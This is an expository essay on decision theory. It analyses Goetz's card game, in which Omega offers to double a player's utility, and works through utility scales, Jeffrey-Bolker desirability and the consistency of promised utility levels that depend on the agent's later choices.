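# Self-referential payoffs: promised utility levels that depend on the agent's own later choices

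## The card game and the ideas needed to analyse it

A self-referential payoff is a prize whose size depends on what the winner does afterwards, which in turn depends on the prize. The prize is usually a level of utility, the number decision theorists use to measure how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Someone promises an agent that winning will bring its utility to a certain level, but the agent's choices after the win help determine how good the win turns out to be, and so whether the promise was true. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, has established ways of handling prizes in money or years of life. Prizes in utility are harder to handle, and even someone with unlimited power could not deliver some of them.

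Phil Goetz described the standard example in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being with extraordinary powers, offers a player an infinitely large deck of cards. Half of the cards carry a star, one in ten carries a skull, and the rest do nothing. Each time the player draws a star, Omega doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life. If the player draws a skull, Omega kills them. The player must decide how many cards to draw, and there is no limit.

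Goetz meant the game as a possible problem for expected utility maximisation, the rule that an agent should pick the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. He was fairly sure that anyone who follows this rule keeps drawing until they draw a skull.

### One card and many cards

Put the utility of death at 0 and the utility of the player's present life at 1. A star then brings the player to 2, and a single draw is worth

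0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4,

which is more than the 1 that the player has by declining. The exact odds matter little. If stars come up with probability s and skulls with probability k, one draw is worth 2s + (1 − s − k), or 1 + s − k, so a draw beats declining whenever stars outnumber skulls. A deck with eleven stars and ten skulls in every hundred cards would still be worth a draw.

Suppose the first card is a star. The player is now at 2 and faces the same deck. Stopping keeps the 2, while drawing again has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.8. The same reasoning applies at 4, 8 and every later level, because each draw multiplies expected utility by 1.4. Each draw also multiplies the player's chance of being alive by 0.9.

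| Cards the player sets out to draw | Chance of surviving them all | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20 million |
| 100 | 0.003% | 410 trillion |

The 20 million in the third row comes entirely from the roughly one in 194 players who survive fifty cards, whose utility averages nearly four billion. Each row has a higher expectation than the one before, so there is no row at which the player has a reason to stop. A player who accepts this argument at every step never stops, and therefore dies with probability 1.

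The same pattern appears in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), where a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years at 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade is attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three awkward implications. If the theory is reckless, it is right to give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one. If it is timid, there are cases where no prize is large enough to justify a slight fall in probability. Otherwise, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

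Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) has the same structure, with Omega making the offers. The player starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Each trade cuts the chance of survival by one part in a million, and the new lifespan is ten raised to the power of the previous one. After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of surviving the next hour is one in 10^1000. Yudkowsky based the case on an argument by Wei Dai and found it more confusing the longer he thought about it.

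Goetz's game shares this difficulty about small probabilities and large prizes, but it also has a second one that the other two cases lack. The devil and Yudkowsky's Omega both offer years of life, a prize whose meaning is clear, and all the trading takes place before the agent receives the prize. In the card game, the prize is an amount of utility, and the player receives it while still holding the right to draw again. Supposing that utility has a ceiling, so that the doublings must eventually run out, might remove the first difficulty, but the second would remain because it arises with only two cards.

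### Utility, events and policies

Utility here is a measure of an agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with an agent who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok between the other two, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the agent considers exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

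In the card game, this method defines what a utility of 2 means. If death has utility 0 and the player's present life has utility 1, a prize has utility 2 when the player is indifferent between continuing that life and a fair coin toss between death and the prize, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The method fixes only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so the zero is a convention, and moving it changes what counts as "double".

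People often misunderstand two things about utility. First, utility already accounts for the diminishing returns of money, so it has no diminishing returns of its own. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that the same sum is worth more to a pauper than to a rich man. A player who would not risk death for a second fortune therefore assigns that fortune a low utility. Second, utility can include more than the player's own pleasure. A player may care about other people, so the prize behind a star may be a cure for somebody else's disease.

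A history is one complete course the world might take, including everything the agent does. In one history of the card game, the first card is a star, the second is blank, and the player then stops and lives for another forty years.

An event is a set of such histories. "The first card is a star" is the event containing every history in which the game opens with a star, whatever happens next. This is ordinary practice in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, for example, treats an agent's acts, the states of the world and the outcomes as sets of possibilities drawn from one large set.

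The value of an event is the average utility of the histories in it, with each history weighted by its probability given the event. In symbols, for an event E with histories h,

V(E) = Σ P(h | E) × U(h).

A player draws one card and stops. If the card is not a skull, it is a star with probability 5/9 and blank with probability 4/9, so the event that it is not a skull has a value of 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 1, or about 1.56.

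A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does at every point where it may have to choose. "Draw one card and stop" is a policy for the card game, and so is "draw until the third star, then stop". The value of an event usually depends on the agent's policy. Suppose one player stops at the first star and another always takes one more card after it. The event "the first card is a star" contains the same histories for both players, but the probabilities of those histories differ. For the first player, histories with a second card have probability zero. For the second, a tenth of the event's probability falls on histories in which the second card is a skull. Calculating the value of having drawn a star therefore requires knowing, or guessing, what the player will do next.

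A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the facts were different. The stopping value at a given point is the value of taking no more cards from there on. For a player who draws a second card, it measures how good life would have been without that card. Omega's offer also uses counterfactuals to set its reference points. The death level, U0, is the player's utility if Omega kills them. The status-quo level, U1, is their utility if Omega does nothing. The promised level, U2, is the utility Omega attaches to a win. In the arithmetic above, these are 0, 1 and 2.

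Theorists disagree about whether counterfactuals belong in the calculation of expected utility. To evaluate an act, an agent needs the probability of each outcome supposing it performs the act. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theorists consider how the act would affect the outcome, and some of them use the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent performed the act. With a well-shuffled deck, the two methods give the same number, because a player's decision to draw carries no information about which card is on top. They can differ when somebody has arranged the deck or the prize after predicting what the player will do.

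Omega is such a predictor. It appears in many thought experiments, and *My Fundamental Question About Omega* (2010) lists its usual traits: it predicts perfectly, bears the player no malice, and does not lie. The card game also requires that Omega can deliver any prize it promises. These stipulations rule out the sensible objections a real person would raise to such an offer, such as that the stranger with the cards is probably a fraud.

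### What the promised level measures

Omega tells the player that drawing a star will bring utility U2, but the player will choose again after drawing it. It is therefore unclear what U2 is the utility of.

The promised utility could be the value of the event "the first card is a star". That event contains every history that begins with a star, including the player's later decisions about further cards and their consequences. Or it could be the stopping value after the star, which is the utility the player would have by stopping there. The arithmetic that made the second card look attractive implicitly used this second reading, since it compared the 2 that the player keeps by stopping with the 2.8 that another card offers. The two readings coincide if the player stops but can differ if the player draws again, and if Omega means the first, a second promise may contradict the one before it.

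Goetz's phrase "Double your utility for the rest of your life" could also describe a rate, so that every remaining year becomes twice as good. A winner who drew a skull ten minutes later would then have had only ten minutes at the doubled rate. This prize is coherent, but we cannot assign the winner a utility of 2, or any other definite level, until we know how long the winner will live.

The value of a prize of that kind depends on the winner's later choices. This is true of nearly every prize and is not paradoxical. Someone who wins a house may live in it, let it or leave it empty, and how much they benefit depends on which they choose, though the house itself stays the same. The agent values the house by working out the utility of each use and predicting which one it will choose.

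The dependence is still harmless when the choice affects what the prize is. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects the player to leave a second, open box untouched, and otherwise leaves the closed box empty. The open box always holds $1,000. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to take both boxes, but they agree about what the boxes contain in each case. *Counterfactual Mugging*, which also involves Omega, is similar. Omega asks the player for $100 after a coin toss goes against them. Had the toss gone the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 if it had predicted that the player would hand over the $100 after losing. What the player receives depends on a prediction of what they would do, but the rules specify every possible payment in dollars, so one can list the payments before asking what they are worth.

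A payoff works differently when it is defined as the value of an event that contains the choice. If a bank gives a customer $1,000, it has finished its part once it hands over the money. But if it guarantees that the customer's balance will be exactly $2,000 in a year, and leaves the customer free to deposit and withdraw money, it has made a claim about the customer's conduct as well as its own. It can keep this guarantee only by foreseeing every deposit and withdrawal and adjusting its gift to match.

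Omega is in the second bank's position if it promises that the event "the first card is a star" has value U2. That value is an average over histories, with weights that depend partly on the probabilities of the player's later choices. Those choices depend on what the player has been given and on what Omega has said about it. To make the promise true, Omega must find a prize for which the average equals U2, given how the player responds to both the prize and the promise. If the player has no more decisions to make, Omega only has to choose a good enough prize. If the player must next decide whether to accept another promise of the same kind, there may be no prize that makes the first promise true.

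## What a promise to double someone's utility says

Suppose the player may draw only one card, so that no later choice can interfere with the promise. Omega's offer is still incomplete, because the zero on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is only a convention. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* states that an agent with utility function U makes the same choices as an agent with function aU + b, for any number b and any positive number a. Multiplying by a doesn't affect the offer, since doubling a quantity means the same in any unit, but adding a nonzero b changes which outcomes count as twice as good.

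### Where zero lies

The table's four rows represent the same player's preferences. The first row uses the familiar scale, with death at 0 and the player's present life at 1. Each later row adds a constant to every utility, which doesn't change any of the player's choices.

| Constant added | Death | Present life | Twice present life | That prize on the first scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
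| 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

On the second scale, Omega must give the player something so good that they would accept a 10/11 chance of death to get it. A star leaves the player's utility unchanged on the third scale and is worse than a skull on the fourth.

*Pinpointing Utility* illustrates the same difficulty with the example of a wizard who turns someone into a whale, an event rated at "10.3 Awesomes". The number is meaningless until we know how other outcomes rate on the same scale.

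Setting the utility of losing at 0 makes "double" definite, but the size of the prize then depends on what losing involves. If the present is 1, a prize at 2 has to improve on the present by as much as the present improves on losing. A small treat is enough if the loser has to listen to someone scratch a chalkboard for fifteen seconds, but the prize has to be enormous if the loser faces fifty years of torture.

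### A prize measured from death

An early reply to Goetz in 2009 repaired the offer by stating it in terms of differences. Omega knows the death level U0 and the status-quo level U1, where U0 is the lower of the two, and a star brings the player to

U2 = U1 + 3(U1 − U0).

With death at 0 and present life at 1, this gives U2 = 4, which seems an odd way to write "double". The explanation lies in the odds. Other calculations in the same discussion give the player a one-half chance of surviving each card, which suggests a simplified deck with equal numbers of stars and skulls and no blanks. A draw from that deck is worth

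½U2 + ½U0 = ½(4U1 − 3U0) + ½U0 = 2U1 − U0.

This exceeds the death level by 2(U1 − U0), twice the status quo's lead over death. The formula therefore doubles the value of the player's position before the card is turned, which requires a star to quadruple the lead. If a star only doubled the lead, a draw at even odds would be worth exactly U1, and the player would have no reason to prefer drawing to declining. Goetz's deck has fewer skulls, so a star at 4 makes a draw worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4, compared with 1.4 for a star at 2.

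The formula survives any change of scale. Replace each utility U by aU + b, and the right-hand side becomes

(aU1 + b) + 3[(aU1 + b) − (aU0 + b)] = a[U1 + 3(U1 − U0)] + b,

which is aU2 + b, the old prize on the new scale. The constant cancels inside the brackets. If we multiply every utility by 5 and add 9, for instance, death moves to 9 and present life to 14. The formula then gives 14 + 3 × 5 = 29, which is also where the old prize of 4 lands.

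We can also state the promise without utilities. A prize is at U2 if the player would be indifferent between keeping their present life and taking a gamble with a one in four chance of the prize and a three in four chance of death.

The repair works only if the player prefers living to dying and death has a finite utility. If the player's present life is worse than death, U1 − U0 is negative, and under the formula a star makes that life even worse. One of Goetz's readers gave death a utility of minus infinity and so drew no cards, adding that they rounded tiny probabilities down to zero so they could still leave the house. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom excludes such preferences. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

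*VNM expected utility theory* points out that, on the axiom's harshest reading, anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality for the green pair. The essay also describes an alternative that Melvin Hausner developed in 1952, in which an agent compares options by a primary utility and uses a secondary one only to break ties. An agent whose primary utility is the chance of survival would refuse any deck containing a skull, whatever the value of U2.

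### Whether the offer is trivial

Once we translate the prize into choices, the answer to Omega's question seems to be contained in the offer. Some participants in the 2009 discussion concluded that the thought experiment was empty. Their argument, applied to the even-odds deck, has four premises:

1. "Your utility" means von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which records the player's preferences between gambles and nothing else.
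2. A player has such a utility only if their preferences obey the axioms. They can compare any two gambles, they never prefer in a circle, they satisfy continuity, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses their ranking of those two (the independence axiom).
3. Omega is honest. If it promises U2, then the player has a utility, and Omega has a prize for which the player would accept anything up to three chances in four of death.
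4. The deck carries only one chance in two of death.

It follows that the player already prefers drawing to declining, so asking whether they should draw amounts to asking whether someone who prefers to draw should do so. The argument also works for a star set at a utility of 2. Such a prize is by definition worth a 50% chance of death, and Goetz's deck has five stars for every skull.

If this is right, the game cannot count against expected utility maximisation, though Goetz thought it might. Someone might refuse the card even after careful reflection. If their preferences break the axioms, they have no utility for Omega to double. If their preferences obey the axioms but they regard no prize as good enough, an honest Omega would never have made the offer.

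A defender of the thought experiment replied that people do not start out with a complete list of their preferences. They work out what they prefer by arguing about cases, and they also have to decide whether to maximise expected utility at all. We can build a machine with two settings, a probability for each history and a function that gives each history a number, whether or not anybody's preferences fit it. The machine picks the act with the highest expected value of the function. If Omega offers to double the function at favourable odds, the machine takes the card whatever its settings, so it cannot match the preferences of a person who still judges on reflection that taking the card is wrong.

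The critic answered that the story also involves the function, since Omega has to double something. If Omega doubles the function that matches the person's considered preferences, the person and the machine cannot disagree about the card. If it doubles some other function, their disagreement shows only that the machine was given the wrong one. The two sides never agreed on this.

The critic seems to be right about the offer as stated. The defender's claim about "whatever settings" is too strong, because some utility functions have a maximum and Omega cannot double utility beyond it. But the defender is right that people can discover their preferences by considering extreme gambles, provided somebody describes the prize in ordinary terms. One participant proposed that Omega heal every other sentient being in the universe and let them all live and grow forever, and would accept a 0.001 chance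 of this against a 0.999 chance of death without hesitation. Another participant would refuse the gamble. If death has a utility of 0 and present life has a utility of 1, the prize has a utility above 1,000 for the first participant and below 1,000 for the second, and neither could have learned this from a promise of "1,000 units".

A real test of the axioms likewise needs outcomes that we can describe without mentioning utility. *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of a parent who does not mind whether her son or her daughter gets a free car, but would rather toss a coin for it than choose between them. Independence rules out this preference, since it implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. The description of the case leaves open whether the parent or the axiom is right.

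### Doubling something other than utility

The card game becomes a substantive problem again if Omega doubles something we can measure independently of the player's choices between gambles, such as happiness. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls happiness "experienced utility" to distinguish it from the utility that describes choices. Suppose Omega offers to double someone's happiness, but would also kill five strangers in a distant country and erase all memory of the deal. Many people would refuse, even though they would never feel any guilt if they accepted.

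A broader measure would score each complete history by how well it fits everything the player values. Call this score the goodness of the history, V, and suppose it has a natural zero, here the player's death. "Double" then has a clear meaning. But the axioms allow the player to maximise the expected value of f(V), for any increasing function f, instead of the expected value of V itself. A player whose f flattens out is cautious about goodness, as most people are about money.

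A player whose utility is f(V) = ln(V + 1), where V is the goodness, still gives death a utility of 0. The table shows how this player assesses a card from Goetz's deck when a star doubles V.

| Goodness now | Stopping value | Value of drawing one more card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| 32 | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.56 |

The player, starting from a goodness of 1, maximises expected utility by drawing until the fifth star brings them to 32 and then stopping. A player with the same f whose life already has a goodness of 1,000 maximises it by declining the first card.

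This is a sensible answer, but to a different question from the one Goetz asked. If Omega doubles the player's utility, making utility logarithmic doesn't lead the player to refuse, because Omega will choose a larger prize. For the player at V = 32, doubling V means raising it to 64, while doubling ln(V + 1) means raising V to 1,088. The player refuses a card with the first prize and accepts one with the second. Much of the resistance to the card game may come from people who hear "double your utility" and picture twice as much of something they enjoy.

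### When utility has a ceiling

Larger prizes will not help Omega if the player's utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome can exceed a certain level. The axioms allow this, and continuity requires such a ceiling if it is meant to cover gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. Without a ceiling, some gamble would have infinite expected utility, and the player would give up any certain good for the slightest chance of playing it.

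With death at 0, Omega can double a player's utility only if that utility is at most half the ceiling. Above that point, no prize would make the player accept even odds of death. For example, a player with f(V) = V/(V + 1) has a utility that approaches 1 without reaching it. If their present life has a goodness of 1, their utility is ½, and doubling it would require a level that no history reaches. Omega therefore cannot honestly offer to double this player's utility, although it can double their goodness any number of times. The 2009 formula reaches its limit sooner, at a quarter of the ceiling, because its star quadruples the difference between the player's utility and the utility of death.

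Omega could double other players' utility several times. One of Goetz's readers could not imagine any future worth a 0.999 chance of death, and guessed that they would take no more than ten cards before Omega admitted that it could not double their utility again. On the usual scale, that puts their maximum utility at no more than 1,000. Nine doublings from 1 reach 512, and a tenth would need 1,024. Under the 2009 formula, four stars reach 256 and a fifth is impossible.

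A ceiling also limits the total risk a player will accept, even if Omega varies the odds and splits its offer into many small wagers. Suppose a wager raises the player's utility from u to u′ with probability s and otherwise kills them. A player who compares the wager with stopping accepts only if s × u′ is at least u, so s must be at least u/u′. The minimum chance of surviving a series of wagers is the product of these fractions, which simplifies to the starting level divided by the final one. A player who starts at 1 with a ceiling of 1,000 therefore never accepts a series with less than a one in a thousand chance of survival, whereas without a ceiling there is no such minimum.

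The drawback of this protection is timidity, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. At a level of 999, the same player would refuse any prize, however large, that carried more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

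## Valuing an event that already contains later choices

With only one card, Omega's offer is definite once we fix a zero for utility, and Omega can honour it as long as the player's utility can rise far enough. A second card creates a problem that remains even with a fixed zero and a high upper limit on utility. A participant in the 2009 discussion raised it by asking what the promised level, U2, measures.

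The participant took U2 to be the value of drawing a star, including the value of any later draws. Omega has announced this value as a single number. If later rounds could raise it, the announcement would have been false.

The even-odds deck, where the 2009 formula sets a star at 4 on the usual scale, illustrates the conflict. Omega promises that the first star is worth 4 and gives the winner a life with a stopping value of 4. It then offers a second card on the same terms, so a second star would raise the stopping value to 16. A player who accepts has an even chance of 16 or 0, which is worth 8. If Omega was always going to offer the second card and the player was always going to take it, the event "the first card is a star" was worth 8 from the beginning, and Omega was wrong to say 4. With a third card, the event would have been worth 16, and with a fourth, 32.

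Omega could avoid the conflict by promising 4 to a player who stops after one star, 16 to a player who stops after two, and so on. These promises are consistent because each concerns a different event. But Omega would no longer be telling the player how good it is to draw a star.

### Utilities for propositions

The argument assumes that drawing a star has a utility, but in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory it has none. Savage gave probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, and an act such as drawing a card leads from each state to an outcome. A star on top of the deck is a state, so it has no utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage's outcomes must be specific enough to include everything that affects how good they are. "I drew a star" doesn't qualify as an outcome because it leaves out what the player does next, which matters a great deal to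 how good the result is.

Richard Jeffrey dropped the division between states, acts and outcomes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, beliefs and desires both attach to propositions, which we can treat as sets of possible worlds, and therefore as events. The value of an event, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is the average value of the different ways in which it can come about. If the events E1, E2, …, En exclude one another and together make up E, then

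V(E) = Σ P(Ei | E) × V(Ei).

The earlier formula calculated the value of an event by averaging over complete histories. Here we can divide the event E into parts that are uncertain prospects with their own values, and the formula gives the same number however we divide it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies this to a student before an exam. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing a utility of −8, and she is 90% confident of passing. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she doesn't study, she has more fun, which raises the utility of passing to 5 and of failing to −2, but she is only 20% confident of passing. Not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she does better to study.

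The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory. The most distinctive condition is averaging. If two events exclude each other, the event that either happens cannot be better than both or worse than both. So if a star is worth 4, its possible continuations cannot all be worth more than 4. If a second star would bring the player to 8, some other continuation must be worth less than 4.

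Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, also describes a method of calculation that suits the card game. We add up the utilities of all the histories in an event, weighting each by its probability at the start, and then divide by the probability of the event:

V(E) = (1 / P(E)) × ∫ U dP, with the integral taken over E.

We call the integral the event's total. Unlike averages, totals add up across separate events. If a star has probability ½ and value 4, its total is 2, so the totals of all the separate ways the game can continue after a star must add up to 2.

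One way to divide the event is by what the player does next:

V(star) = P(stop | star) × V(star and stop) + P(draw | star) × V(star and draw).

Jeffrey's theory can value an event that already contains later choices because it treats the player's own acts as propositions with probabilities. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* uses "richness" for the requirement that a theory accommodate every proposition the agent can consider, including those about what the agent will do. Richness is useful in a game with several rounds, where the same draw is at first a distant possibility, then a choice, and finally a fact. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that agents assess their own options as if from the outside. Theorists disagree about which later choices an agent should predict it will make.

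### When the value of an event changes

An event's utility can change when the agent's beliefs change. The participant in the 2009 discussion concluded that utility cannot change, because each utility is the value of a particular event, but this holds only while beliefs stay the same. As Schwarz observes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if you prefer A to B and learn that A is more likely than B, the event "A or B" becomes more desirable. If the student hears that the exam will be easy and becomes 95% confident of passing if she studies, the value of studying rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

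If she studies, sits the exam and passes, her utility is 1, but this is the value of a narrower event, "I study and pass". Given her beliefs before the exam, studying is still worth 0.1. If she recalculates after passing, the formula gives 1 for studying as well, but only because the probability of failing is now zero.

A lucky player can therefore end up above the promised level even if Omega told the truth. Suppose the first star is worth 4, and a second star would bring the player to 8. A player who draws both has learned that they are in the better half of the event Omega described. In the other half they are dead, with utility 0, so the average is ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4, as Omega promised.

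The promise therefore fixes the average utility, and later rounds can only spread utility around that average. More generally, an agent who updates on evidence in the usual way cannot expect the evidence to raise the value of its situation on average. If it did, its present valuation would be too low.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, apply a similar principle to agents who are still working out what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits them both. London and Mohseni require the value an agent gives an act now to equal the value it expects, on average, to give the act after such reflection. An agent who expects to value dividing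 the orange more after reflection should raise its estimate now.

They also prove that, under broad conditions, an agent gains in expectation by reflecting before it acts. This is compatible with the principle because the gain comes from being able to choose between finer acts, such as different ways of dividing the orange. The right to draw a second card is valuable for the same reason, since the player can pick the better of "star and stop" and "star and draw". But anyone who foresees that choice must include its benefit in the value of the first star. Omega foresees it, so the promised level must already include the benefit, and the player cannot collect it as an extra.

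### The exact promise in numbers

In an exact promise, Omega states that the value of the winning event equals U2. Participants in 2009 argued about such promises without calculating what prizes would make them true. The following calculation is the author's own.

The deck again has even odds, with death at 0 and the status quo at 1. Let S(n) be the stopping value after n stars, so that S(0) = 1. Let W(n) be the value of the event that the player has drawn n stars, including whatever they do next. Omega promises that each star will be worth four times the current stopping value:

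W(n + 1) = 4S(n).

A player who stops after n stars has W(n) = S(n). A player who draws again has an even chance of another star or death, so

W(n) = ½W(n + 1) + ½ × 0 = 2S(n).

Drawing is therefore worth twice as much as stopping, and a player who maximises expected utility draws whenever Omega offers a card and S(n) is positive.

The first promise gives W(1) = 4S(0) = 4, however many cards follow. If Omega offers no further card, the player has to stop, so S(1) = 4. If Omega offers one more card, the player will take it, so W(1) = 2S(1) and S(1) must be 2. The possibility of a second win makes up the rest of the promised 4. The second star is then worth W(2) = 4 × 2 = 8, half of the 16 the player might have expected from multiplying by four twice.

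The table extends this to longer games. Its last column shows the value of the game if Omega instead promises to quadruple the stopping value with each star.

| Cards on offer | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | Stopping value after the last star | Value of the game, exact promise | Value of the game, quadrupled stopping value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | – | 8 | 2 | 4 |
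| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 | 2 | 1,024 |

With N cards, the stopping value doubles with each star until the last, which gives the player 2^(N+1). The chance of drawing N stars in a row is 1 in 2^N, so the game is worth 2 at the start for any finite N. We can also get this from the first promise, since an even chance of an event worth 4 is worth 2.

At the start, then, the player has no reason to prefer a ten-card game to a one-card game. Yet a player in the ten-card game has a reason to take each card when it comes, and will almost certainly die as a result. Someone who plans to stop after the third star has one chance in eight of reaching a stopping value of 8, so the plan is worth 1, the same as declining to play. Stopping after any other star before the last is also worth 1, so all the benefit of the game comes from the final prize.

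A ceiling on utility limits Omega less under an exact promise. The ceiling of 1,000 that allowed only four quadruplings allows eight exact promises in a row, because the last requires a prize of only 512.

### Whose probabilities the promise uses

The prize behind the first star depends on whether a second card will follow, so Omega has to plan the whole game before it awards any prize. Suppose Omega doesn't mention a second card, so the player assumes there is only one, draws a star and receives a life worth 4. Omega then offers a second card, on which a star is worth 16. Was the original promise true?

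Given the player's beliefs at the time, it was, because the first star was worth 4 to someone who expected no further offer. The surprise changed those beliefs, which changed the value of the event. But Omega knew that it would make the second offer and that the player would accept, and given that knowledge the star was worth 8. If Omega also knows the order of the deck, the star was worth either 16 or 0 given everything it knows. An exact promise is therefore incomplete until we choose which probabilities to use. The calculation above uses the odds of the deck and a correct forecast of Omega's offers and the player's choices. This seems the fairest reading of a promise from an honest predictor, since it treats the cards as random but doesn't let Omega gain an advantage by hiding its own plans.

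Another problem is that Jeffrey's theory doesn't define S(1), the value of stopping after the first star, if the player is certain to draw again. Stopping then has a probability of zero, and the theory ranks only propositions that the agent considers possible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this restriction austerity and treats it as a virtue, because agents don't have to form preferences about things they are sure won't happen. But Omega has promised four times S(1), so in this case the theory doesn't define the promised utility either.

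We could suppose that the player has one chance in a million of stopping by mistake. Stopping then has a value in Jeffrey's theory, and S(1) becomes about 2.000001 instead of 2. Alternatively, we could treat S(1) as a counterfactual, the value the player's life would have if they stopped. Causal decision theorists have developed versions of Jeffrey's framework that allow this, in which an agent asks what would follow from an act. The two approaches give nearly the same result in a game with a fixed number of cards.

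### An unlimited supply of cards

In Goetz's game, the player can keep drawing as long as they like. Suppose Omega makes an exact promise about every star, and the player receives utility only after they stop. A history is then worth 0 if the player eventually draws a skull, no matter how many stars came first, or if they draw stars forever.

Omega cannot keep all of these promises, whatever prizes it assigns. The first star must be worth 4. If S(1) were zero or negative, drawing again would be worth 2S(1), which is also zero or negative, and the star could not be worth 4. So S(1) is positive. The second star must then be worth 4S(1), which is also positive, and by the same reasoning S(2) and every later stopping value are positive. At each point, drawing would be worth twice as much as stopping if Omega's promise were true, so a maximiser always draws. But a player who always draws dies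 with probability 1 and receives nothing, so the first star is worth 0 instead of the promised 4.

This is easy to miss because the equations have a solution. If S(n) = 2^n and W(n) = 2^(n+1) for every n from 1 onwards, each promise agrees with the next. The problem appears in Bolker's totals. The total for drawing n stars is the event's probability, 1 in 2^n, times its supposed value, 2^(n+1), which is 2 for every n. Histories that end in a skull contribute nothing to this total, so Omega must always deliver the whole 2 to players who are still drawing. In a finite game, Omega does so after the last card. Here Omega always postpones it, and the only history left at the end, an endless run of stars, has probability zero.

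The contradiction depends on the player being certain of another offer. Suppose that after each star Omega offers another card with probability q, and otherwise ends the game. A star then has a value of

W(n) = (1 − q)S(n) + q × 2S(n) = (1 + q)S(n).

Since W(1) is still 4, the first stopping value is 4/(1 + q). This is 4 if there is never another card and 2 if there always is, matching the earlier results. With q = 0.5 it is about 2.67, and with q = 0.99 it is about 2.01.

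For any q below 1, Omega can keep every promise, even though no card is certain to be the last. The total that it still owes after n stars is 2 × [2q/(1 + q)]^(n−1), which shrinks towards zero because the fraction in brackets is less than 1. Omega delivers the promised utility in the histories where the offers end while the player is alive, and the game is worth 2 as before. When q equals 1, the total never shrinks. A fixed chance that the player stops by mistake has the same effect as a chance that Omega stops offering cards, so the one-in-a-million slip, which barely matters in a finite game, is enough to make an unlimited series of exact promises consistent.

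This fix requires unbounded utility, because the stopping value grows with every star and the game has no maximum length. It also relies on Omega, or the player's own unreliability, to end the game. A maximiser who never makes mistakes and always has another card available still makes the first promise false. One response is for Omega to promise that the winning event is worth at least U2.

### Later choices in the baseline

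The status-quo level U1, the baseline for Omega's promise, is also the value of an event that contains later choices. A player whom Omega leaves alone may change jobs, move abroad or have children, and U1 averages over all these possibilities. Omega can easily predict such choices and calculate U1, as long as the choices don't depend on what it promises.

Declining the card may not be the same as never having seen it. One participant in 2009 could not imagine living meaningfully after refusing a wager that might heal everyone else in the world. For that person, declining is worth less than U1. They should therefore compare drawing with the life they would have after declining, even though Omega bases the prize on the life they would have had without the offer.

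A more serious problem arises if "does nothing" means only that Omega does nothing today. Suppose Omega will return tomorrow with one final offer, and the player loses nothing by waiting. Tomorrow's star will be worth 4, so tomorrow's offer is worth 2. Today's baseline is therefore 2 instead of 1, so a star drawn today must be worth 8, which makes today's offer worth 4. With three days of offers, the first is worth 8. Exact promises had removed this growth from the game, but it returns because the baseline includes the value of later offers.

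If the offers never end, the baseline, B, has no consistent value. A star today must be worth 4B, so today's offer is worth 2B. But if Omega does nothing today, the player will face the same offer tomorrow, so the baseline must also be worth 2B. The only finite number that equals twice itself is 0, and B cannot be 0, because a player can decline every card and keep their current life, which has a utility of 1. Omega can avoid this problem by setting U1 to the utility the player would have if it never made another offer, which is why the calculation of the exact promise used the stopping value as its baseline.

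## Promising at least a level, and the player who never stops

The 2009 participant who noticed that Omega's promises can conflict also suggested fixing this with a minimum promise, in which Omega states that the value of the winning event is at least U2. Later rounds can then raise that value without making the earlier statement false.

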